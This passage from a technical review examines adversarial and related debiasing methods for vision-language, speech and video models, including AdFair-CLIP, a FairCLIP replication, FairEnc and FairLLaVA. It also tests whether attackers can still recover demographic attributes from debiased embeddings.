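| Race, few-shot | 16.05 | 10.47 | 8.69 | 44% |
| Race, transfer | 11.68 | 9.25 | 8.20 | 32% |
| Gender, zero-shot | 11.64 | 10.28 | 8.69 | 45% |
| Gender, few-shot | 6.98 | 6.12 | 5.13 | 36% |
| Gender, transfer | 10.57 | 10.02 | 8.98 | 32% |

In the zero-shot test by race, accuracy also rose, from 57.78% to 60.91%. With groups of equal size, at least one group must have got better results, so the gap can't have closed only because accuracy fell in the better-served groups. Berg and colleagues' method, included as a baseline, had a gap of 9.65 points and an accuracy of 59.33%.

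The rise in accuracy may be partly due to the balanced test set. If each disease is equally common in every racial group in that set, race doesn't help predict the disease, and a model that relied on race in training will make mistakes. Hiding race then improves accuracy. In an ordinary hospital, where disease rates do differ by race, the same change could lower accuracy. This conflict between hiding race and accuracy makes medicine a hard case, and the balanced test leaves it out. The test set also has no healthy patients, so it measures how well a model distinguishes five diseases but reveals little about who would wrongly be told they are healthy.

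The average improvement for race drops from 54% in the zero-shot test to 32% in the transfer test, but these tests differ in both the training hospital and the use of a trained classifier. The few-shot test also uses a classifier, so its 44% is a better comparison for the transfer result. Even the drop from 44% to 32% is partly due to ordinary CLIP having a smaller gap in the transfer test. AdFair-CLIP's own equalized-odds gap fell slightly after transfer, from 8.69 to 8.20 points, although its demographic parity gap grew from 2.27 to 3.73.

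Yi and colleagues also trained a version whose adversary received only the image features. For race, this version reduced the zero-shot gap from 15.80 to 8.16 points, and adding the report features reduced it by another 2 points. For gender, adding the reports made almost no difference (8.80 against 8.69). They conclude that pairing images with reports can carry demographic information into the model even when the reports don't mention it. The race result is consistent with this, but the 2-point difference is small for a test of this size.

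If a model were right 60% of the time for all three racial groups, and each group had 150 test images, the best and worst groups would still differ by about 7 points on average because of which images happened to be in the test. This estimate pools the five diseases. For a single disease, with 30 images per group, chance gaps would be more than twice as wide. AdFair-CLIP's remaining gap of 6.04 points is no larger than the 7 points expected by chance, and its 3-point lead over FairCLIP doesn't establish which method is better. The gain in accuracy comes to about 14 more correct images out of 450.

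Yi and colleagues averaged results over three training runs and report standard deviations between 0.22 and 5.18 percentage points, but they don't say which results these belong to. The deviations measure variation between runs and don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test images. In AdFair-CLIP's favour, all models were tested on the same images, and its gap was smaller than ordinary CLIP's in all six comparisons. The six comparisons share those images and some of the encoders, so they are weaker evidence than six independent experiments would be.

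### FairCLIP and its replication

FairCLIP pursues a related aim with a direct penalty in place of an adversary. For each patient in a batch, Luo and colleagues compute the similarity score between the eye image and the patient's own note. They then compare the distribution of scores in each group, $S_a$, with the distribution in the whole batch, $S$, and train CLIP to minimise

$$L_{\text{con}}+\lambda\sum_a d(S,S_a)$$

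Here d is the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other, with an added smoothing term. If a group's scores are 0.20 and 0.30 and the batch's are 0.30 and 0.40, each score has to move by 0.10.

Luo and colleagues reported that FairCLIP significantly improved both fairness and accuracy. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiments and could not confirm either improvement. They found that the published code departed from the paper in several ways:

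- The paper uses each image's score with its own note. The code uses the sum of the squared scores between the image and every note in the batch, so a patient's value depends on who else is in the batch.
- The code divides a group's scores by their total before measuring the distance, a step missing from the paper.
- The code chose the best version of the model by its results on the test set. A version that did well there by luck would be kept, and its reported results would be too good.

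Bakker and colleagues moved model selection to the validation set and ran the original code three times for each attribute. The table shows equalized-odds gaps in zero-shot tests for glaucoma before and after adding the FairCLIP penalty.

| | Luo and colleagues, smaller encoder | Luo and colleagues, larger encoder | Bakker and colleagues, smaller encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15.11 → 10.50 | 10.79 → 18.30 | 12.14 → 14.89 |
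| Gender | 9.95 → 2.97 | 4.29 → 8.14 | 6.24 → 9.43 |
| Ethnicity | 15.33 → 14.30 | 11.56 → 13.03 | 16.09 → 11.41 |
| Language | 16.97 → 17.15 | 10.84 → 11.05 | 17.39 → 9.33 |

The original results were mixed, and all four gaps widened with the larger encoder. In the replication, two gaps widened and two narrowed, while the AUROC for detecting glaucoma fell from 0.701 to between 0.642 and 0.663, depending on the attribute. Standard deviations reach 11.5 points, so few of these changes are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

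The narrower language gap is not a success either, because AUROC fell for English speakers, Spanish speakers and speakers of other languages. For Spanish speakers, it fell from 0.628 to 0.509, which is almost chance.

The penalty reduced the Sinkhorn distance, as designed. In the model trained on race, the distance fell from about 12,200 to 31 for Black patients and from about 4,800 to 29 for Asian patients. Yet the race gap was 14.89 points in this model and only 7.04 in the model trained on language. Bakker and colleagues also wrote a version that follows the paper's description. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on most attributes, and its distances for Black and White patients were larger. On FairFace, where the task was to recognise gender, the equalized-odds gap between racial groups fell by about one point, less than the standard deviation.

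### What the replication means for adversaries

Adversarial training on the image-note score would have the same target as FairCLIP, because even the best adversary can't predict a patient's group from the score when every group has the same distribution of scores. The replication is therefore a warning about any method that equalises this score, adversarial or not. The score measures how well an image matches the patient's own note, but the diagnosis depends on two other scores, one for "A photo of glaucoma" and one for "A photo of non-glaucoma". Suppose every patient's image matches its note with a score of exactly 0.30. The groups would then be equal by FairCLIP's measure, but the detector could still miss half the cases in one group and none in another.

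AdFair-CLIP's adversary receives the features from which the model computes all its scores. If the best possible adversary failed on those features, every diagnosis based on them would satisfy demographic parity, which equal image-note scores can't ensure. So the replication doesn't show that AdFair-CLIP fails, and Bakker and colleagues didn't test any adversarial method. But the replication does show that success on a training objective, including an adversarial one, is poor evidence of fairness, so error rates have to be measured separately for each group.

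Luo and colleagues compared FairCLIP with an adversarial version of CLIP based on Beutel and colleagues' method. The adversarial version did not consistently beat ordinary CLIP on a measure that combines overall AUROC with the differences between groups. Luo and colleagues blame the difficulty of adversarial training, but they may also have tuned this rival baseline poorly. Some evidence also favours FairCLIP, which narrowed all six gaps in Yi and colleagues' X-ray tests. Those results come from different data and from the same small test set as AdFair-CLIP's.

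Akash, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision*, wrongly describe FairCLIP as adversarial. Their comparison with it is unreliable, because the AUROCs they list for FairCLIP by race, gender, ethnicity and language are the same, after rounding, as those they list for ordinary CLIP. Their own method uses neither an adversary nor demographic labels and gives more weight to the training examples that the model handles worst. On the glaucoma data, it reduced the ethnicity gap from 17.10 to 3.50 points but raised the race gap from 24.00 to 36.36. (They add the differences in true positive and false positive rates, so their gaps are larger than those above.)

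### FairEnc: one adversary for four attributes

AdFair-CLIP and FairCLIP need a separate model for each attribute, although a clinic would want one model that is fair for all of them. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) trains a single glaucoma model to be fair across race, gender, ethnicity and language together. Its adversary passes the image features through a shared network and then through four output layers, one for each attribute. The image encoder learns to raise the sum of the four losses.

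FairEnc has two other parts that reduce bias:

- A language model rewrites each clinical note, once without demographic details and five times with random ones. The text encoder then learns to give versions of the same patient's note similar embeddings.
- A mutual-information penalty approximates each image's features as a mixture of 64 learned patterns and discourages the mixture from differing between groups.

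In zero-shot tests on Harvard-FairVLMed, the equalized-odds gap fell from 12.99 to 6.99 points for race, from 8.19 to 5.29 for gender and from 13.95 to 11.61 for language. It rose from 6.94 to 10.97 for ethnicity. AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.740.

Elhabebe and colleagues also trained versions with some parts left out, which lets us estimate the adversary's contribution. The gaps below are averages over the four attributes, with standard deviations over three runs where available. The figure for ordinary CLIP is calculated from its four separate gaps.

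| Parts used | Average equalized-odds gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 10.5 | 0.684 |
| Adversary alone | 13.6 ± 4.7 | 0.703 |
| Rewritten notes and adversary | 14.1 ± 2.7 | 0.750 |
| Mutual-information penalty and adversary | 12.7 ± 3.1 | 0.729 |
| Rewritten notes and mutual-information penalty | 10.3 ± 2.8 | 0.739 |
| All three | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 0.740 |

Adding the adversary to the other two parts narrowed the average gap by 1.6 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. It barely changed the AUROC, so the gain in accuracy over ordinary CLIP came from the other parts. Used alone, the adversary left a wider average gap than ordinary CLIP did.

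Even the gain of 1.6 points depends on the adversary's weight, λ. At the chosen value of 1, the average gap was 8.72 points. Halving λ raised it to 14.21 and doubling λ raised it to 15.96, both well above the 10.29 measured without an adversary. Either the method works only in a very narrow range, or the chosen setting was partly lucky. The baseline is uncertain too. For ordinary CLIP with the same encoder and dataset, the ethnicity gap was 6.94 points in this paper, 15.33 in Luo and colleagues' paper and 16.09 in the replication. These differences are larger than most of the reported improvements.

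Elhabebe and colleagues also examined how differences in disease rates between groups affect debiasing. In their training data, glaucoma rates are similar across gender and ethnicity groups but differ considerably across race and language groups. Debiasing for gender and ethnicity together worked well, with an AUROC of 0.736. Debiasing for race and language together gave an AUROC of 0.619, compared with 0.733 for race alone and 0.702 for language alone. The researchers suggest that the uneven rates make the losses for race and language interfere with each other.

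This fits the theory that hiding an attribute correlated with a disease also hides signs of the disease. But in theory, fully hiding all four attributes should lower the AUROC at least as much as hiding two of them, and with all four the AUROC was back at 0.740. The result for race and language also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so unstable training may explain much of the drop.

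Elhabebe and colleagues also tested FairEnc's image encoder on FairFundus, a new set of 1,158 images from 656 patients in Egypt, taken with a different kind of camera. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. Compared with ordinary CLIP, FairEnc reduced the equalized-odds gap from 3.31 to 2.53 points for gender and from 9.72 to 6.50 for age, even though it had not been trained to hide age. But overall AUROC fell from 0.751 to 0.717, and it also fell for women, men and all three age groups. The drop was largest for the youngest group, from 0.810 to 0.735.

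## Does it work for assistants that generate text and for audio and video?

Berg and colleagues' adversary took ten similarity scores as input. An assistant that writes radiology reports has no such scores. It produces one word at a time, and a disparity may lie in what the text leaves out, such as a finding it mentions for men but not for women. An adversary can still use the assistant's hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the network computes, but the developer has to choose a layer and decide how to combine the hidden states from different words.

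A model with several input channels can also pick up the attribute from any of them, whether a face, a voice, or what a person says. AdFair-CLIP's adversary removed somewhat more racial disparity when it received report features as well as image features. Cleaning each channel separately isn't enough, even in theory. Suppose the face and voice encoders each pass on one bit, and the two bits match for women and differ for men. Neither bit alone reveals gender, but the two together reveal it exactly. The adversary therefore has to read the channels after the model combines them.

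Some answers should mention the protected attribute. *ViD* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that calls a female guard a man because its language model associates guards with men. ViD corrects this by changing how much attention the model pays to the image, so that the assistant relies more on what the picture shows, including the guard's gender. An adversary that erased gender from the hidden states would remove the information the assistant needs to describe her correctly.

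Very few studies train assistants against an adversary, even though Tan and colleagues found disparities to correct in current assistants. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) describes fine-tuning on rebalanced data as the typical earlier approach. The closest precedent for adversarial training is in visual question answering, where models answer short questions about pictures.

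### What an adversary cost in visual question answering

Around 2018, visual question answering models often answered from the question alone, for example saying "tennis" to most questions that began "What sport". In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) trained an adversary to predict the answer from only the question's embedding. They used reversed gradients to train the question encoder to make the adversary fail, so that the model would have to use the image. Their target was a language shortcut rather than a protected attribute, but an adversary against gender could have the same side effects.

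They tested the method on VQA-CP, which divides a dataset so that answers common in training are rare in testing. The adversary raised one model's accuracy from 25.0% to 27.2%. Adding a second loss term, which rewards the model for becoming more certain of its answer once it has the image, raised accuracy to 33.3%. When λ was too high, the question embedding no longer encoded even the type of question, and the model failed to learn that the answer to a "What color" question should be a colour.

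Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, used a stronger model and found larger gains and much larger losses. The table shows accuracy on the first version of VQA-CP, for test questions with reversed answer patterns and for held-out questions with the same patterns as the training data.

| | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed patterns, all questions | 37.9% | 45.7% |
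| Reversed patterns, yes/no | 42.6% | 77.6% |
| Reversed patterns, other (not counting) | 42.7% | 27.0% |
| Same patterns, all questions | 65.8% | 46.9% |
| Same patterns, yes/no | 87.0% | 65.3% |
| Same patterns, other (not counting) | 56.4% | 37.2% |

The whole gain came from yes/no questions. On other questions, the model failed to use helpful words in the question. For example, it answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture, and it no longer benefited from the fact that mustard is usually yellow. Training was also unstable, and many runs failed to converge when λ was above 1.

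Even the yes/no gain may not mean that the model was using the image. In training, "no" was the answer to about 90% of questions starting "Is there a", and the test reverses that pattern. A model that had only stopped relying on the pattern should do about equally well on this test and on one that keeps the pattern, but this model did 12 points better on the reversed test. The two tests contain different mixes of questions, which may explain some of the difference. Debiasing may also have overcorrected, so that the model now favours whichever answer was rare in training. Grand and Belinkov also chose their settings by accuracy on the reversed test, because they had no suitable validation set, and this makes the gains look better than they would be on new data.

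### FairLLaVA: an adversary under another name

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an assistant that writes chest X-ray reports to minimize the mutual information between its hidden states and the patient's age, race and gender. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. It is intractable to compute for hidden states, so they estimated it with a small classifier.

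The classifier reads the hidden states of a middle layer, averaged into one list h per patient, and learns to predict the attribute a. The assistant then learns to write good reports while lowering

$$L_{\text{MI}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\ln p(a_i\mid h_i)-\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\ln p(a_i\mid h_j)$$

where B is the number of patients in the batch and p is the classifier's probability. The first term uses each patient's own label, and the second uses other patients' labels. Take a batch of one man and one woman, and suppose the classifier gives the man a probability of 0.8 of being a man and the woman 0.4. The average log-probability is −0.37 for their own labels and −1.26 for the swapped ones, so the penalty is 0.90. If both patients got the same probability, it would be zero.

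This fine-tuning changes only small added sets of weights (adapters) and the layer that passes image features to the language model. The image encoder and the original language model stay frozen.

Bhosale and colleagues present FairLLaVA as an alternative to adversarial methods, but its classifier is an adversary because it learns to predict the attribute while the main model learns to defeat it. The first term of the penalty is the adversary's loss with a minus sign. The second term doesn't prevent overshoot either. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, the penalty would be −0.90, lower than at zero leakage, although gender would be just as easy to read. True mutual information can't be negative. The estimate depends on the classifier staying accurate as the assistant changes, so the two are trained together.

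They avoid the usual adversary because it needs a separately pretrained classifier and, in their tests, made the assistant lose clinical knowledge. The table compares their method on MIMIC-CXR with a baseline that uses such an adversary and with LLaVA-Rad, a radiology assistant without debiasing. RadGraph-F1 measures agreement with the radiologist's report on findings and how they relate, and GREEN is a language model's score for clinically important errors. Higher scores are better for both. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst group averages.

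| | LLaVA-Rad | Adversarial baseline | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1, all patients | 29.8 | 10.6 | 28.5 |
| Gap by race / age / gender | 6.2 / 20.0 / 2.2 | 3.5 / 1.6 / 0.6 | 3.5 / 5.6 / 0.5 |
| GREEN, all patients | 35.8 | 9.4 | 34.3 |
| Gap by race / age / gender | 8.0 / 16.9 / 2.3 | 3.0 / 11.3 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 12.3 / 1.8 |

The adversarial baseline narrowed every gap by producing poor reports for all groups. FairLLaVA kept most of the report quality and narrowed five of the six gaps, but the racial gap in GREEN widened. The changes were much smaller on PadChest, a Spanish collection, where the age gap in GREEN fell from 31.5 to 30.5.

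The baseline's sharp drop in performance is weak evidence against adversaries in general. Bhosale and colleagues attribute it to the pretrained classifier, whose gradients remove clinical information along with the attribute. But when they debiased FairLLaVA for age only, GREEN was 33.1 with a pretrained, frozen classifier and 34.1 with one trained alongside the assistant. A frozen classifier therefore can't by itself explain the baseline's fall to 9.4. The baseline also differed from FairLLaVA in its loss, its layers and the number of attributes, and it may have been badly tuned. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that such methods need careful tuning.

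Their headline measure also needs care because its ranking of models can depend on the units. It divides the overall score by one plus the gap, with both in percentage points. Using GREEN scores and gender gaps, a method that reweights the training data gets 23.4 and LLaVA-Rad gets 10.9, although LLaVA-Rad's reports score 35.8 overall and the reweighted model's only 24.4. With the same scores and gaps written as fractions, the order reverses, and the results are 0.24 and 0.35. It is safer to compare the scores and gaps separately, though even these are uncertain for small groups. One analysis of 2,000 test cases included only 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients.

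### Models that also generate images

Omni-modal models handle several kinds of input and output in one network. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Janus-Pro-7B and BAGEL-7B, on writing text, generating images and describing images. It compared prompts that ask for fairness, edits to the model's internal activations or weights, and fine-tuning on balanced data, none of which uses an adversary.

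OmniDebias tries to remove stereotypes without removing gender. It computes how the hidden states change between pairs such as "male CEO" and "female CEO", or "male nurse" and "female nurse". It treats the average change as legitimate knowledge of gender, and whatever differs from one occupation to the next as stereotype. After filtering out differences due to the occupations themselves, it deletes the main directions of what is left. This suits assistants better than erasing gender entirely, provided the method separates knowledge from stereotype correctly. A stereotype that applied equally to every occupation would be part of the average, so the method would not remove it.

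In Janus's generated images, the more common gender's share fell from about 88% to 82% after this edit, and to about 81% with a fine-tuned version (calculated from the paper's parity score). The measure for describing images is the average absolute log-ratio between a group's share of the images given a label and its share of the images that the label fits. The edit lowered this from 0.22 to 0.12 for gender, from 0.25 to 0.17 for race and from 0.40 to 0.23 for age. Text changed little, with the average distance between descriptions of men and women in the same occupation falling from 0.16 to 0.15.

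The rival methods' results show how hard it is to correct all the biases together. One fine-tuning method nearly eliminated the gender and race skews in Janus's image descriptions, reducing each to 0.04, but the age skew rose to 0.44. An editing method made BAGEL's descriptions fairer by gender and age but less fair by race. OmniDebias improved every combination of attribute and task that Lin, Yuan and colleagues tested. They leave audio and video to future work.

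### Speech emotion: one gap closes and others open

Disparities may be worse in audio. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models, including the now superseded Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found lower accuracy and larger differences between groups in audio tasks than in image and video tasks.

The most direct test of adversaries on audio is in speech emotion recognition. Earlier studies had found them effective for models that assign a single emotion to each clip. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) let a clip have several emotions and compared 13 debiasing methods. They used MSP-Podcast, which has 324 hours of podcast speech and eight emotions, and CREMA-D, which has 7,442 clips of actors and six emotions. To create a strong bias, they changed the training data so that one gender had 20 times as many clips as the other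 for each emotion. In MSP-Podcast, for example, anger came mostly from men and sadness mostly from women. They did not change the test data.

The results below use WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Reweighting gives clips from the rarer gender more weight in training. F1, averaged over emotions, combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are right.

| | Ordinary training | One adversary | Three adversaries | Reweighting |
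|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast: demographic parity gap | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| CREMA-D: demographic parity gap | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
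| F1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The adversaries brought the models closer to demographic parity but much further from equalized odds. A second speech model, XLSR, showed the same pattern. Reweighting narrowed all the gaps, though it lowered F1 somewhat on MSP-Podcast but not on CREMA-D.

Lin, Chou and colleagues suggest that emotions overlap, so removing gender disturbs the relationships among them. They didn't test this against a single-emotion version of the same data. They also kept only clips in which more than half of the raters' votes went to one emotion, which leaves less overlap to disturb.

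The conflict between the two fairness criteria is at least as likely a cause. In the altered MSP-Podcast training data, 47% of the women's clips are sad, compared with 0.4% of the men's. The adversary doesn't receive the emotion label, so it pushes the model to detect sadness equally often in both groups. The comparison didn't include an adversary that received the label.

The size of the jump is also suspicious. On MSP-Podcast, the typical difference in F1 between women and men rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The test clips are split fairly evenly by gender, so an overall F1 of 0.39 would put the gender with the higher score at roughly 0.63, far above what ordinary training achieved. There is no obvious reason why hiding gender would cause such an improvement. The paper also describes the speech encoder as frozen in one passage and as trained against the adversary in another. The direction of the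 result fits the theory, but the exact figures need to be replicated.

### Video, and where a disparity enters

An early use of adversarial debiasing on video was in models that judge personality and suitability for a job interview from short clips. The labels are people's first impressions. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) found that raters favoured women for interview invitations and on every personality trait except agreeableness, while ratings correlated negatively with African American appearance. A model that reproduces the ratings also reproduces these preferences, so demographic parity is easier to defend here than in medicine.

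*Mitigating Biases in Multimodal Personality Assessment* (Yan, Huang and Soleymani, 2020) used the same videos and found that the channels had different patterns of bias and that combining them added more bias. Both an adversary and balanced training data reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy. More recent work has tried other methods, such as the causal modelling in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026).

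If the channels differ, knowing which one carries a disparity helps in choosing where to put an adversary. That channel can vary between models. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) debiased image and text encoders separately and found more gender bias in CLIP's image encoder, but more in the text encoder of PaliGemma2, a vision-language assistant.

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited their reimplementation of MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos. The classifier has one branch for video frames and one for text, which combines transcribed speech with on-screen words. The audit compared languages, not demographic groups, using 482 clips in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 with no clearly detected language. The largest gap in false positive rates was 8 percentage points, between the undetected group (2 errors in 12 harmless clips) and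 English (4 in 46), a difference well within chance.

Their first technique for locating a disparity is to remove one channel at a time and measure the gap again. Removing speech or on-screen text barely changed the gap. Removing the video closed it, but only because the classifier stopped working and flagged every clip, regardless of group. This result therefore doesn't show that the video caused the disparity.

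The second technique leaves the model unchanged. The auditor trains a simple classifier to predict the group from each branch's features, then compares its score with the score it gets when the group labels are shuffled. The score was 0.71 for the text branch, against 0.30 with shuffled labels, and 0.34 for the video branch, against 0.33, which is no better than chance. Language can therefore be predicted from the text branch's features, as expected, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it unfairly.

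The third check measured how much of each clip's text reaches the model. MTikGuard cuts the text off after 64 word pieces. Vietnamese needs more pieces for the same number of characters, so the typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the typical English clip 76%. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant. Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the classifier with a longer limit, so it's unknown whether the lost text changes any decisions. Raising the limit could restore the missing words. An adversary on the text branch could hide which language a clip was in, but it couldn't restore those words.

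## Is the attribute gone once the adversary fails?

During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy often falls to chance, which is 50% for two groups of equal size. This shows that one classifier failed at one point in training, but the guarantee on later decisions requires every possible classifier to fail. To check whether the attribute can still be predicted, a researcher freezes the encoder after training and trains a new classifier, called the attacker, on its embeddings.

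### How an adversary can fail while the attribute remains

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. The adversary multiplies it by 2 and predicts "man" when the result is above zero. It is always right, with an average loss of 0.127. Now the encoder adds 3 to everyone's coordinate, which puts men at 4 and women at 2. The same adversary now labels everyone a man, so its accuracy drops to 50% and its average loss rises to about 2.0. The encoder's objective rewards this change, but the embeddings reveal as much as before, because an attacker who uses a cut-off of 3 can still classify everyone correctly.

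A real adversary would soon correct its cut-off, but by then the encoder would have changed again. The adversary gets only a few updates between changes, while the attacker trains on fixed embeddings for as long as necessary. An attacker can therefore succeed even with the same architecture as the adversary.

An adversary can also fail because its capacity is limited. In the earlier example, a face bit and a voice bit match for women and differ for men. If each bit is 0 half of the time in both groups, an adversary that can only compute a weighted sum of the bits does best by giving everyone a probability of one half, however long it trains. A small neural network can learn to compare the bits and predict gender perfectly.

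### What attackers recovered from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg ran this test on tweets. They trained a recurrent encoder, which reads text word by word, to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The sentiment labels came from emojis they had deleted from the tweets. The adversary predicted the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were guesses based on dialect and location. All groups were equal in size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

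For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. An attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, attacker accuracy was 59.7%. The other pairs of task and attribute gave similar results, with every adversary's accuracy close to 50%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without / with adversary |
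|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed about half of the leakage or more in one case, sentiment and race, and much less for gender and age.

Because the groups are equal in size, the formula 2 × BA − 1 converts these accuracies into parity gaps. At 56.0%, using the attacker's guess from the embeddings as a yes-or-no decision would select the two groups at rates 12 points apart. At 59.7% the gap is 19 points, and at 63.1% it is 26. A developer who trusted the adversary's 49.0% would have expected a gap of 2 points. These are gaps that some later decision based on the embeddings could produce, and the sentiment classifier's own gap may be much smaller.

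Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary:

- **Larger adversaries.** A hidden layer of 8,000 units instead of 300 reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. No larger adversary helped with sentiment and race.
- **A heavier weight.** Setting λ to 5 reduced accuracy on age from 57.3% to 53.2%, but task accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.0%. For sentiment and race, no other weight beat the default of 1.
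- **Several adversaries at once.** Five adversaries with different starting weights reduced accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% and on gender from 58.5% to 54.1%. Two adversaries made race easier to predict, at 57.4%.

The best figures are probably somewhat too low, since they were picked from more than a dozen settings compared on the same tweets. Results were worse when sentiment was correlated with race in training. For this test, Elazar and Goldberg balanced the attacker's data so that it could not score well from sentiment alone. The attacker reached 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Every larger or more heavily weighted adversary did worse than the standard one.

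Attackers also reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy on held-out parts of the encoder's own training data. This suggests that the leakage was not just due to overfitting, in which the encoder learns to hide the attribute only in its training tweets. Rare words may explain some of the leakage. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words, which perhaps received too few updates in training to lose their association with a group.

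In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, question how far the gender and age results extend. They repeated the experiments on mentions and tested the attackers on writers who did not appear in the training data. The attackers' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On texts from other sources, it was within 3 points of chance in every case except age in blogs (55.1%). The attackers did no better against encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on patterns peculiar to one collection of tweets.

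The study did not retest race, where the leakage had been largest and where an attacker had already succeeded on unseen tweets. It also tested each attacker on a different source without retraining it. An attacker trained on blogs might find different clues to gender in the blog embeddings, so the study shows that these attackers don't transfer between sources, but not that embeddings of new texts reveal nothing.

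### What remains in image models

The objects around a person in a photograph can reveal the person's gender even if the person is out of sight. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, therefore measured leakage against a baseline. They trained models to recognise objects in COCO photographs and actions in imSitu photographs. An attacker then predicts gender from a model's scores for each object or action. For the baseline, a second classifier predicts gender from the true labels, with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy. The difference in how well the two predict gender, which they call bias amplification, is the leakage that the labels don't explain.

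The adversary in the table below worked on the network's last convolutional layer. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | COCO, ordinary training | COCO, with adversary | imSitu, ordinary training | imSitu, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy | 70.46 | 64.92 | 76.93 | 62.65 |
| Accuracy from labels with random errors | 60.53 | 60.35 | 56.46 | 56.02 |
| Bias amplification | 9.93 | 4.57 | 20.47 | 6.63 |
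| F1 on the task | 53.75 | 52.54 | 40.11 | 37.85 |

The attacker's accuracy above chance fell by 27% on COCO and 53% on imSitu. The paper reports that model leakage fell by over 53% and 67%, respectively, but those figures are the reductions in bias amplification.

Covering every person in the COCO images with a black box left the attacker's accuracy at 64.00%, about the same as after adversarial training, but reduced F1 to 41.81. Much of the remaining signal must therefore come from the surroundings, and adversarial training reached the same level with a far smaller loss of F1. When COCO was balanced so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, the labels predicted gender with only 53.15% accuracy, but the model's outputs still did so with 63.22%. Adding an adversary lowered the accuracy from the model's outputs to 54.91%.

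The estimates for COCO varied only from 68.5% to 71.0% across different attacker sizes and amounts of training data. But the attacker received the model's outputs, not the internal features from which the adversary was removing gender. The best attacker on those features would do at least as well, because the model computes its outputs from them.

Attacking features directly worked much less well. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used gradient reversal to hide patients' sex in chest X-ray models. Newly trained attackers still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.950 in a model for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.947 in one for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 under ordinary training. A class-conditional adversary did no better. Yet the oedema model had an equalized-odds gap of only 3.3 points, so a small measured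 disparity is not evidence that the attribute is gone.

### Attacks on debiased CLIP embeddings

Few papers on debiasing CLIP test whether an attacker can still recover the attribute afterward. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli plotted the component that their method subtracts from image embeddings and found that it clusters by gender, age and race. This confirms that the component carries information about these attributes, but the embedding left after subtraction may carry it too.

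Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, did train attackers to predict attributes from debiased embeddings, for two debiasing methods that don't use an adversary. SFID replaces the 100 coordinates (of 512) that best predict an attribute with neutral values. Their own method, SPD, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses from the embeddings, and repeats. The table gives the accuracy of linear attackers on FairFace embeddings, with each attribute debiased separately.

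| | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Original CLIP | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID | 94.0% | 70.9% | 59.6% |
| SPD, 5 directions removed | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| SPD, 10 directions removed | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |

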